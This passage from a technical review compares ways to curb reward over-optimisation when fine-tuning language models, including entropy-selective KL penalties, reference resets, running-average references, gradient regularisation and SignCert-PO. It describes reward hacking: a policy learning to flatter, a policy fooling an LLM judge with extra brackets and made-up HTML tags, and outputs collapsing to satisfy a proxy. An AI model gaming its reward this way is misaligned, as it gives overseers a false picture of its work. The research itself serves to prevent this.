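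The reward was exact, so this experiment could not test for over-optimisation. The penalty was also heavy, with a coefficient of 5 and a maximum reward of 1, so a lighter uniform penalty might have produced some of the same gain. The rule does not help when the reference model is confident and wrong, because the penalty for moving away from the mistake is then strongest.

### Archer

*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to larger models with a method called Archer, which ranks the tokens in each response by entropy. The top 20% have no KL penalty and a wide clipping range of 0.5, while the other 80% have a KL penalty with a β of 0.001 and the usual clipping range of 0.2. High-entropy tokens tend to be words that connect steps of reasoning, and low-entropy tokens tend to state facts or complete words. Archer is meant to let training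 change how the model reasons while preserving its factual knowledge.

Archer ranks tokens by entropy within each response because some responses have much lower entropy than others. With one threshold for a whole batch, as few as 4.34% of the tokens in a low-entropy response might count as high-entropy. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics and programming benchmarks.

| Model size and task | Starting model | GRPO | Archer |
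|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, mathematics | 46.8% | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| 4 billion, mathematics | 48.3% | 61.6% | 67.1% |
| 8 billion, mathematics | 49.7% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| 30 billion, mathematics | 53.3% | 68.8% | 74.6% |
| 1.5 billion, programming | 17.0% | 26.8% | 29.8% |
| 4 billion, programming | 23.9% | 38.7% | 39.8% |

These gains are measured against GRPO runs with no KL penalty, so they don't show an improvement over a uniform penalty. Liu and colleagues state that a uniform penalty slows learning considerably and lowers the final score, but the published results do not include a run with one.

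Archer's ablations show that the penalty on low-entropy tokens helps. On one programming benchmark, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 26.6% without it, 29.4% with a β of 0.001 and 26.2% with a β of 0.005. Without the penalty, the model learned quickly at first but then became repetitive, and with the larger β it learned more slowly. The clipping range also matters. When all tokens had the usual range of 0.2, the score was 27.7%, about halfway between GRPO's 26.0% and Archer's 29.4%.

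*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also restrains low-entropy tokens, and adjusts the penalty using a covariance that identifies the tokens that contribute most to a loss of variety. It addresses entropy collapse, where the policy settles on a few responses and stops exploring. The paper describes its aim as preventing "over-optimization", but entropy collapse can happen even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Archer's tests likewise measure accuracy and repetition, not whether the gap between proxy and true reward grows.

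### Lifting the penalty to shorten reasoning

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, remove the penalty from some tokens for a different reason. They want models to reason in fewer words, and a penalty for departing from a long-winded reference model discourages that.

Selective KL anchoring compares each token's log-probability with the average for its response, then treats the tokens in the ten-token windows with the highest totals as core tokens. In one response, an early "Wait" scored above average and introduced a useful correction, while a late "Wait" scored far below average and led to about 700 more tokens of needless checking.

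Core tokens always keep the KL penalty, with a β of 0.001. The other tokens keep it unless the response exceeds a length limit. The trainer then removes their KL penalty and pushes their probabilities down, with more force the further the response exceeds the limit.

With a model of 0.6 billion parameters, selective anchoring and GRPO with a uniform penalty both averaged 42.3% on four mathematics benchmarks. Selective anchoring used 2,023 tokens per response and GRPO used 4,461. But only selective anchoring was trained with pressure to shorten responses, so the difference in length may come entirely from that pressure. Adding the same pressure to GRPO while keeping the KL penalty on every token would show whether lifting the penalty on some tokens matters.

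The closest available comparison is a second method by Zeng and colleagues, which keeps the uniform penalty. It raises the advantage of core tokens in correct responses and lowers the advantage of other tokens when a response is too long. The table gives average accuracy, with tokens per response in brackets.

| Model | Starting model | Selective KL | Uniform KL, adjusted advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
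| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.7% (5,890) | 42.3% (2,023) | 36.3% (1,806) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 59.6% (4,741) | 56.1% (1,698) | 55.9% (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.4% (6,132) | 61.0% (1,886) | 62.3% (2,026) |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 59.6% (5,515) | 62.0% (2,919) | 62.6% (2,992) |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9% (6,252) | 62.7% (1,476) | 68.3% (2,313) |

The method with the uniform penalty was more accurate on three of the five models, so making responses shorter does not require lifting the penalty. The tests also stopped every response at 8,192 tokens, which gave shorter reasoning an extra advantage because the model was more likely to reach an answer before the limit.

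Zeng and colleagues measured only accuracy and length. They also warn that confidence can be misleading. A model they fine-tuned on shortened reasoning fell into repetitive errors that it predicted with high confidence, and the selection rule could wrongly classify this repetition as core reasoning.

### Exploits that begin at an uncertain token

Exempting uncertain tokens from the penalty could make over-optimisation worse, because an exploit may begin at one of them. In the earlier example, the reference model flatters one time in ten. Suppose the first token decides between the plain and the flattering answer, and the model is nearly certain of every later token, so all the divergence comes from the first token. A uniform penalty with β = 1 held flattery to 23%. Archer's rule would exempt the first token because it has the highest entropy, and the policy could then flatter every time without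 incurring any KL penalty.

The same rule still restrains an exploit made of tokens that the policy would otherwise almost never write, such as misspelt words in the middle of a fluent sentence. How well the rule works therefore depends on where in a response the exploit begins. An exploit that uses a stock answer, for instance, may change only the last few tokens.

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) takes the opposite approach for this reason. It modifies DPO so that the tokens with the most influence on the reward count for more in both the reward and the KL penalty. The paper argues that this influence makes them "highly susceptible to reward hacking". Less important tokens can move more freely. Importance is not the same as entropy, but the token that decides between a plain and a flattering answer would probably rank high on both, so Archer would give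 it a weaker penalty and this method a stronger one.

The best rule may also depend on the kind of training. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the KL penalty during supervised fine-tuning, which often precedes reinforcement learning and trains a model to copy example solutions. The method penalises only tokens with high entropy or high divergence from the reference model, and does not train the model to copy those tokens. Copying one continuation where several are plausible would make the model's outputs less varied and leave fewer alternatives to explore during reinforcement learning.

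## Does it help to move the reference model during training?

If the reference model follows the policy, the penalty measures only recent movement, so it slows learning less. In theory this has the same effect as lowering β, but in one set of summarisation experiments, moving the reference gave a higher true reward than any fixed β tested. But the penalty no longer limits the policy's total drift, and several methods did badly when the reference moved too quickly.

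### Resets and running averages

A reference reset replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy, which returns the penalty to zero. Resets typically happen every few hundred steps, and GARDO also uses them. In the two-response example at β = 0.2, the probability of the better response took 49 units of time to rise from 10% to 50%. If the trainer resets the reference when the probability reaches 10%, the same rise takes 17 units.

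The reference can also move gradually, as a running average of the policy's weights:

new reference = η · old reference + (1 − η) · policy

where η is slightly below 1. Both approaches use the memory that already holds the reference model.

Elastic Reset, a 2023 method, moved the policy rather than the reference model. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), the trainer kept a running average of the policy's weights, periodically replaced the policy with that average, and restarted the average from the initial model. This pulled the policy part of the way back to its starting point, whereas resetting the reference model lets the policy move further from it.

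### Why a reset should only weaken the penalty

The earlier argument linking early stopping to the penalty also applies to resets. If each round of training reaches the penalised optimum and the trainer then resets the reference to the current policy, k rounds at β produce the same policy as a single round at β/k. In the two-response example at β = 0.25, the better response has a probability of 36% after the first round and 97% after the second. A single round at β = 0.125 would also bring it to 97%.

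By this argument, resets can only lead to policies that a smaller β would also reach. Gao and colleagues found that runs with different values of β fell on the same reward–KL frontier, so runs with resets should fall on it too.

### Resets in summarisation

Ackermann and colleagues tested this prediction on summarising Reddit posts. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries, and they trained the proxy reward models on these labelled pairs. They then trained policies with GRPO, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, and reset the reference every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold model scored a policy's summary higher than the one in the dataset.

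| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models, and the smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them. The exception, Qwen 1.5B, already did well with a fixed reference, so it may have had less over-optimisation to prevent.

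For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues tried KL coefficients (β) from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. No fixed β matched the resets. In theory, five rounds of resets at β = 0.3 should be equivalent to training with a fixed β of 0.06. At about that point the two policies had similar proxy rewards, but the one trained with resets had a much higher gold reward.

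They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/i in round i, which gives each round the same theoretical optimum as with resets. This worked notably better than a constant β, but not as well as resets. Some of the benefit of resets therefore seems to come from starting with a heavy penalty and relaxing it, which does not require a moving reference.

These gains are in the final true reward, not sample efficiency. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that resets need many more gradient steps. Longer rounds gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence, but 400-step rounds took too much compute, so they used 200 steps.

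### Flatter optima

Ackermann and colleagues think resets work because a long round lets the policy settle at a flat optimum, where small changes to its weights barely lower the proxy reward. At a sharp optimum, similar outputs can receive very different proxy rewards. If similar outputs have similar true rewards, some of those proxy rewards must be wrong.

They turn this into a lower bound on the reward model's error. Let P be the probability that two of the policy's outputs are within a distance δ of each other but have proxy rewards that differ by more than K. If the true rewards of two such outputs can differ by at most Lδ, which is less than K, then

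excess loss ≥ 2 · ( σ(K) − σ(Lδ) )² · P

where σ is the logistic function and the loss is the one used to train reward models on comparisons. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the bound is 0.013. Guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69, so the guaranteed error is small even when a tenth of the pairs are this sharp.

Measurements during training fit the explanation. After each reset of the Pythia 1B run, the proxy reward rose quickly and the gradient grew. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank. The optimum then became flatter, as measured by the largest drop in reward under 32 random changes to the weights, and the proxy agreed better with the gold model on the policy's current outputs. These quantities changed together within each round, so the measurements alone cannot show that flatness caused the better agreement. Penalising large gradients directly also reduced over-optimisation,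 which is stronger evidence for the explanation.

The proof connecting flat optima to accurate rewards assumes continuous outputs drawn from a normal distribution, but text is discrete. Rewards can also be inaccurate at a flat optimum. For example, if a reward model's score rises smoothly with length, a policy can produce overlong summaries without exploiting sharp differences in score between similar outputs. Ackermann and colleagues mention this possibility but did not observe it.

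The choice of KL estimator may also explain part of the gap between theory and results. The experiments put the penalty in the loss and used k3, the standard estimate in the TRL training library, for which the β/k equivalence does not hold. In the two-response example, two rounds at β = 0.25 with k3 in the loss bring the probability of the better response to 95%, while one round at β = 0.125 brings it to 88%.

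Resets were less useful on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. They raised the win rate from 16.9% to 17.4% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 52.8% to 49.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Ackermann and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a new starting policy and reward model each time. The average win rate was 30.4% with a fixed reference and 30.6% with resets. Resets helped in only one of the three runs, by 3.9 points, and that run had the most accurate reward model.

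### Resets in long training runs

Developers of reasoning models were already resetting the reference model for a simpler reason. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates, so they reset the reference model and cleared the optimiser's stored state when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

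It is surprising that the penalty could dominate, because their β was only 0.0001. One possible explanation is their use of the k3 estimate. If the policy samples a token that was 10,000 times as likely under the reference model, k3 is about 10,000 for that token. Multiplying by β gives a penalty of about 1, which is comparable to a typical advantage. A reset removes the penalty by making the two probabilities equal.

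The clearest evidence comes from the first reset. Towards the end of the first run, the model's score on programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset with no other change to the set-up, validation scores improved again. The reset also cleared the optimiser's state, which may have caused some or all of that recovery. At later stages, Liu, Diao and colleagues also added training data, changed the reward, sampled more responses per prompt and allowed longer responses. The final model scored 14.7% higher than the starting model on mathematics and 54.8% higher on logic puzzles, but these gains come from the whole training procedure. The study has no comparison run with a smaller β and a fixed reference.

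*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a similar rule for a 32-billion-parameter model. The trainer replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps and used a KL coefficient of 0.001.

### A reference that follows slowly

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use a running average instead of resets and work out how it affects the policy's movement. Suppose the reward pushes the policy's weights in a constant direction. Let c be the fraction of the gap between policy and reference that the penalty closes at each step, which depends on β, the learning rate and how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. Their equations imply that the policy eventually moves at

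(1 − η) / (1 − η + c)

times its speed without a penalty. A fixed reference corresponds to η = 1, and the speed is zero because the penalty eventually balances the reward. With η = 0.99 and c = 0.01, the policy keeps moving at half speed. The reference follows at the same speed, a constant distance behind. If c is larger than η, the gap oscillates, and if it is larger than 1 + η, training becomes unstable.

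In their experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search engine. Its average accuracy on seven datasets was 31.2% with GRPO and a fixed reference, and 34.8% with a running average as the reference. Their method also raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks from 50.3% to 52.8%. When they trained all the model's weights, they still needed a small positive β to prevent collapse.

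The best setting tested was η = 0.99 with an update every 10 steps, so the reference reflects roughly the last 1,000 steps. These tasks reward correct answers, so the results show better learning but provide little evidence about over-optimisation.

### Moving the reference in DPO

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) apply both kinds of update to DPO and call the result trust-region DPO.

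DPO often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response, which shifts probability to text outside the dataset. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this shift is hard to reverse because the loss becomes nearly flat once the policy clearly separates the two responses. If m is β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, one term in the curvature of the loss is proportional to σ(m) · (1 − σ(m)), which is 0.25 at m = 0 and 0.018 at m = 4. Updating the reference returns m to zero and restores the curvature.

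The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with a baseline's and corrects for length. IPO and KTO are variants of DPO with different loss functions.

| Method | Fixed reference | Gradual updates | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared fixed and moving references at different values of β, using GPT-4 to rate a smaller model's responses. At low KL divergence, the ratings were similar. At higher divergence, ratings began to fall with a fixed reference, while policies with a moving reference diverged further and reached a higher peak rating. They conclude that lowering β with a fixed reference is not enough to match the results of a moving one.

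Ackermann and colleagues saw little benefit from trust-region DPO on their own summarisation task, where it changed the win rates of their four models by −1.4 to +1.8 points. They speculate that DPO gains less from resets because it has no separate reward model with sharp optima to avoid.

### When an exploit becomes the reference

The main objection to moving the reference is that an exploit learned in one round becomes part of the reference for the next. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a fixed reference, the penalised optimum is at most 1/β nats from the starting model. If the reference is reset to the current model after each round, the limit after k rounds is k/β. At β = 0.25, ten rounds raise the limit from 4 nats to 40.

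In the earlier example with an excellent response and an exploit, when β = 0.25, the two responses each have a probability of 26% after the first round. If the reference is then reset, each reaches 49% after the second. Resets also preserve accidental changes. If training shifts the odds between two equally rewarded responses from 4:1 to 10:1, the penalty against the new reference holds them at 10:1.

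The evidence suggests that reward over-optimisation happens when the reference moves too fast. Zhu and colleagues compared slow and fast running averages as the reference for an image generator trained to render text. The fast average sped up learning, but the divergence from the pretrained model became large and unstable. The pictures collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied the reward but left out the rest of the prompt.

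Frequent updates also did badly in DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. When they reset the reference model every 64 steps, the trained model lost to one trained with ordinary DPO in 59.6% of comparisons and won 30.4%. With resets every 512 steps, it won 47.4% and lost 42.0%. A good interval for one task may not suit another, since the Llama 3 results used resets every 32 steps.

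Even with long rounds, a reset cannot correct a fault in the reward. In the third run by Liu, Diao and colleagues, the model began repeating its answers and failing to stop, so they penalised responses that did not end properly. A reset alone would have made the repetition part of the new reference model's behaviour.

In the summarisation experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the gold reward rose over several resets, which is the best evidence against the objection. Their rounds were long, and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's outputs before each reset. GARDO resets after at most 100 gradient steps, so its policies may have less time to settle.

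### Keeping the original model as a second reference

A trainer can limit total drift by penalising divergence from both the original model and the current policy. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, give the original model a weight of α and the current policy a weight of 1 − α. They show that this is equivalent to a single penalty against a blend of the two:

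blended reference ∝ original^α · current^(1−α)

If every round reaches its optimum, each one multiplies the accumulated log-ratio by 1 − α and adds r/β. The log-ratio approaches r/(αβ), so the policy converges to the optimum for a fixed reference with a KL coefficient of αβ. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, which they used in some experiments, that coefficient is 0.005. This calculation ignores their normalisation of the advantages. With α = 0, the log-ratio grows without limit.

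Their ablation fits this calculation. Lowering α improved performance and made responses longer, but at α = 0 the model over-optimised, writing needlessly long responses and failing to end 8% of them.

In a test of the blended reference, adding the second penalty to PPO raised the share of responses that a model judge preferred to the starting model's from 80.9% to 90.4% on a task that rewarded helpful answers. The full method, dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR), also replaces the usual update with weighted supervised learning. DAR won an average of 92.4% of comparisons with the starting model across summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, while GRPO won 85.2%. Most of that lead came from summarisation, and the two were almost equal on harmlessness.

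He, Qu and colleagues also report that DAR earns more reward at a given KL divergence. But they measure DAR's divergence from the blended reference, which is closer to the policy than the original model is, so the comparison favours DAR.

Zhu and colleagues use the two references for different purposes. They train the generator so that, for any two pictures made from the same prompt, the difference in β · log(policy/moving reference) matches the difference in reward. Comparing pictures for the same prompt cancels the unknown normalising constant in the formula for the penalised optimum. If the moving reference gets too close to the policy, the log-ratio shrinks towards zero and training becomes unstable, so they update this reference slowly and generate pictures with a separate, faster-moving copy. The reward-scaled penalty described earlier keeps the policy close to the fixed pretrained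 model.

The table gives the results for text rendering. DiffusionNFT also uses a moving reference, while the version of Flow-GRPO in the table has a uniform penalty against a fixed reference.

| Training | Text accuracy | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.59 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | 4.89 | −0.81 | 20.53 |
| Flow-GRPO with penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
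| Zhu and colleagues | 0.92 | 5.33 | 0.87 | 22.40 |

Zhu and colleagues' method kept picture quality near the starting model's, while DiffusionNFT rendered text more accurately but produced much worse pictures. Their method did not clearly beat Flow-GRPO on these scores. They say it learns considerably faster than Flow-GRPO, though the two methods also use different training algorithms. A stronger penalty against the pretrained model generally gave better-looking pictures but slowed learning, so adding the pretrained model as a second reference brings back some of the slowdown that moving the first reference was meant to remove.

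## Can something other than a KL penalty restrain over-optimisation?

Some methods can, at least in the experiments published so far. The most promising one penalises steep gradients instead of distance from the reference model. It beat a KL penalty in most tests and took less time to train. Other methods discount rewards that look unreliable, but researchers usually combine these with a KL penalty.

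### Penalising steep gradients

Ackermann and colleagues, who attribute the success of reference resets to flat optima, also propose gradient regularisation, which aims for flat optima directly. It maximises

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the policy's average proxy reward, ‖∇J‖ is the length of its gradient with respect to the weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

At the top of any peak the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero too. But each update uses a noisy sample of outputs, so the policy stays near the top without settling on it. Suppose it is typically 0.01 away, and that the slope grows by 10 per unit of distance on a flat peak and by 1,000 on a sharp one. The slopes are then 0.1 and 10, and at γ = 0.001 the penalties are 0.00001 and 0.1. The penalty doesn't depend on the reference model, so it doesn't limit how far the policy can move to reach a flat peak.

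An exact gradient of the penalty would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model. Ackermann and colleagues estimate it from two ordinary gradients. The trainer computes the gradient g₁ of the loss, shifts the weights by a small step ε · g₁ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest, and computes a second gradient g₂ there. It then restores the weights and updates them with

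g₁ + (γ/ε) · (g₂ − g₁)

where γ absorbs a factor of two. In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so this update was simply g₂.

Gradient regularisation adds little time because the second gradient reuses the outputs that the policy has already generated. In one set of runs, generating the outputs took 7.4 seconds per step. The update took 0.15 seconds with gradient regularisation and 0.06 seconds without it, so the method lengthened each step by about 1%.

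### From flat optima to accurate rewards

The argument that flat optima make the proxy reward more accurate has three steps. First, the penalty favours peaks that are flat in the weights. Second, at such a peak, similar outputs rarely have very different proxy rewards. Third, the earlier lower bound on the reward model's excess loss counts such differences as errors.

The proof of the second step treats an output as a point in a continuous space, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the policy's weights. Suppose that moving this mean by any distance up to D lowers the average proxy reward by at most ℓ. Let c limit how quickly the slope of the proxy reward can change, and let z be the average distance between an output and the mean. The slope at the mean is then at most

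G = ℓ/D + cD/2 + cz

Two outputs within a distance δ of each other can differ in proxy reward by more than K only if at least one of them is further from the mean than

R = ( K/δ − G ) / c

The probability of drawing such a pair is therefore at most twice the probability that a single output is that far away.

For example, if outputs are single numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1, z is about 0.08. Suppose also that c = 10, D = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and K = 0.5. At a flat peak with ℓ = 0.1, the slope is at most 2.3 and R is 0.27, so at most 1.4% of pairs can be this sharp. At a steeper peak with ℓ = 0.4, R falls to 0.12 and the limit rises to 46%.

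Besides the problem that text is discrete, the argument needs a distance measure that places texts with similar meanings close together. The true reward must also change gradually with that distance. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that such gradual change is doubtful in mathematics, where one wrong digit can make an answer worthless. The case for the method therefore depends mainly on experiments.

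### Gradient regularisation compared with a KL penalty

On AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues tuned each method's strength separately and stopped each run early. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers.

| Training | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
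| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

For the largest model, they tried only one value of γ but two of β, so gradient regularisation's lead is not due to a more thorough search.

They also measured how long the 1.5-billion-parameter model took to reach its stopping point on eight GPUs in each of the three repeats described earlier.

| Repeat | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
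|---|---|---|---|
| First | 29.9 min, 25.1% | 32.9 min, 22.3% | 22.1 min, 28.3% |
| Second | 41.1 min, 27.6% | 35.4 min, 27.1% | 8.5 min, 29.2% |
| Third | 19.8 min, 38.5% | 14.8 min, 42.4% | 17.3 min, 40.2% |

Gradient regularisation was faster than the KL penalty in every repeat, taking 16 minutes on average compared with 30, and it reached a higher win rate. Part of the difference may come from its higher learning rate of 0.000005, against 0.000003 for the other methods. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method, so gradient regularisation may tolerate larger steps. They stopped the runs early, so the results do not show whether training could safely continue.

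In a second set of experiments, they trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Correctness earned up to 2 points and formatting up to 3, so a policy could earn most of the reward from formatting alone. A rule checked the answer in some runs, while in others it was judged by a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct solution. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

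| Training | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a rule scored the answers, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 points, while gradient regularisation raised it by 4. When a judge scored them, the larger model's accuracy collapsed to 1.9% without regularisation, far below where it started. In a run with the smaller model, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and gradient regularisation produced the better model.

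These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the KL penalty. Its coefficient of 0.05 came from the earlier experiments without further tuning, and a lighter penalty might have reduced accuracy less where a rule checked the answers. Ackermann and colleagues also didn't tune the strength of gradient regularisation, but they tried two learning rates for it and report only one for the KL penalty.

A developer can also use the gradient to detect over-optimisation without knowing the true reward. In an unregularised run with a judge, the gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the reward. Gradient regularisation also made a weak judge more useful. With the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, it reached the same accuracy as unregularised training with a 4-billion-parameter judge, in 84 minutes instead of 88.

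On MATH, a harder set of problems, gradient regularisation raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.3% to 57.6%, compared with 54.8% for unregularised training. Part of the gap came from difficult questions. In categories where the starting model was right less than a fifth of the time, accuracy without regularisation fell from 15.2% after 250 steps to 14.3% after 1,000, while with gradient regularisation it rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues count the focus on easy questions as reward hacking, although the rewards for improving on easy questions are accurate.

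Gradient regularisation does not always beat a KL penalty. On Reddit summarisation, the best of several single runs with Pythia 1B produced summaries that beat the dataset's 58.4% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a well-tuned KL penalty and 78.1% for reference resets. The gradient regularisation runs were ablations of the method's design, so more tuning might have helped.

Where this method works, it avoids most of the slowdown that a KL penalty causes, because nothing pulls the policy back towards its starting point and the extra computation is small. The developer still has to choose γ, which needed tuning in the experiments with trained reward models.

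### Discounting fragile advantages

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the sign of the advantage. If the reward model gives a bad summary the wrong sign, the update makes that summary more likely. The paper's method, sign-certified policy optimisation (SignCert-PO), calculates how much the reward model would have to change to flip each sample's sign, and gives less weight to samples whose sign flips easily.

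A reward model usually converts a response into a list of numbers, or features, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Let w be the weights in that sum, h the features of one response and h̄ the average features of the responses to the same prompt. The advantage is A = w · (h − h̄). A change to w can alter A by at most the size of the change times ‖h − h̄‖, so the smallest change that brings A to zero has size

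Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Ono and colleagues call this the certified sign-preservation radius. The trainer then multiplies each advantage by

1 − ε/Δ

which gives the least favourable advantage for that response if w is wrong by up to ε.

Suppose a reward model uses two features and its score is the first one, so w = (1, 0). Four summaries of one post differ from the average features by (0.8, 0.6), (0.5, −1.2), (−0.3, 0.4) and (−1.0, 0.2). Let ε be 0.4.

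| Summary | Advantage | Distance from average features | Radius | Weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| B | +0.5 | 1.30 | 0.385 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| C | −0.3 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| D | −1.0 | 1.02 | 0.981 | 0.59 | −0.59 |

Summary B's advantage is larger than C's in absolute terms, but its features are much more unusual. A change of 0.385 to the reward model's weights is enough to flip the sign of B's advantage. B's weight in the update is slightly negative, so the update now makes B a little less likely.

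In practice, the trainer chooses a fraction q and sets ε so that this fraction of the batch has a radius below ε. At q = 0.4, the update for 40% of the samples goes against the reward model's ranking. Those samples tend to be near the average, so most of the reversed updates are small.

The method handles weak signals better than confident mistakes. An exploit with a very high false score has a large advantage, so it also gets a large radius unless its features are unusual. Ono and colleagues found that the weights during training depended mostly on the size of the advantage and much less on the features. On one task, a version that ignored the features raised the win rate from 21.0% to 54.3%, and the full method raised it to 60.0%, so most of the gain came from discounting near-ties.

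### SignCert-PO's results

Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with GRPO under an ordinary KL penalty and with three other methods. Two, uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) and BSPO, appeared earlier. UWO lowers the reward when several reward models disagree, and BSPO discourages unfamiliar tokens. The third, AdvPO, estimates uncertainty from the reward model's features and its training data, and uses a pessimistic reward. The table shows how often a gold model preferred each policy's output to a reference response. The first four columns of results are for Reddit summaries and the last two are for AlpacaFarm.

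| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 1.5B, AlpacaFarm | Qwen 3B, AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| UWO | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
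| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO has the highest score in five of the six columns, but its lead is clear only for Pythia 1B and for Qwen 1.5B on AlpacaFarm. In the other three columns where it leads, the margin is small compared with the variation between random seeds. In the sixth, Qwen 1.5B on summaries, it scores 12 points below BSPO and no better than the KL penalty alone. Ono and colleagues wrote their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO because they found no public code.

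GRPO with Pythia 1B scored 21.0% after 2,000 steps, when the policy had badly over-optimised. At its best point during training, the policy averaged 55.8%. Stopping there would have closed most of the gap to SignCert-PO, which peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. SignCert-PO's main advantage in this setting was that the developer did not need to find the right moment to stop.

The baseline may also have used the wrong β. For Pythia 1B, Ono and colleagues tried six values from 0 to 0.2 and chose 0.01, but tested none between 0.01 and 0.1. Ackermann and colleagues reached their 62.2% with a β in that range, on the same task and with the same gold model, although their reward model was trained on more than twice as many comparisons.

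SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. At β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. At β = 0.005 and β = 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than GRPO with the same penalty. It may therefore let a developer use a lighter penalty, which would recover some learning speed, but Ono and colleagues did not measure how many samples each method needed to reach a given score. The weighting adds almost no time to a training step, which takes about 7.5 seconds with or without it.

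Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate, which developers do not have in practice. The best setting can differ between models. With Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO won 60.0% of comparisons at q = 0.4 but only 20.3% at q = 0.1, which was no improvement over the baseline. With Qwen 1.5B, it did better at q = 0.1, winning 66.0% of comparisons, than at q = 0.4, where it won 60.1%.

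The benefit also depends on the reward model's training data. With 116,000 comparisons, SignCert-PO improved Pythia 1B by 39 points. With 2.3 million, which made the reward model overfit, it did worse than GRPO at every value of q tested. Its best win rate was 56.1%, compared with 64.1% for GRPO.

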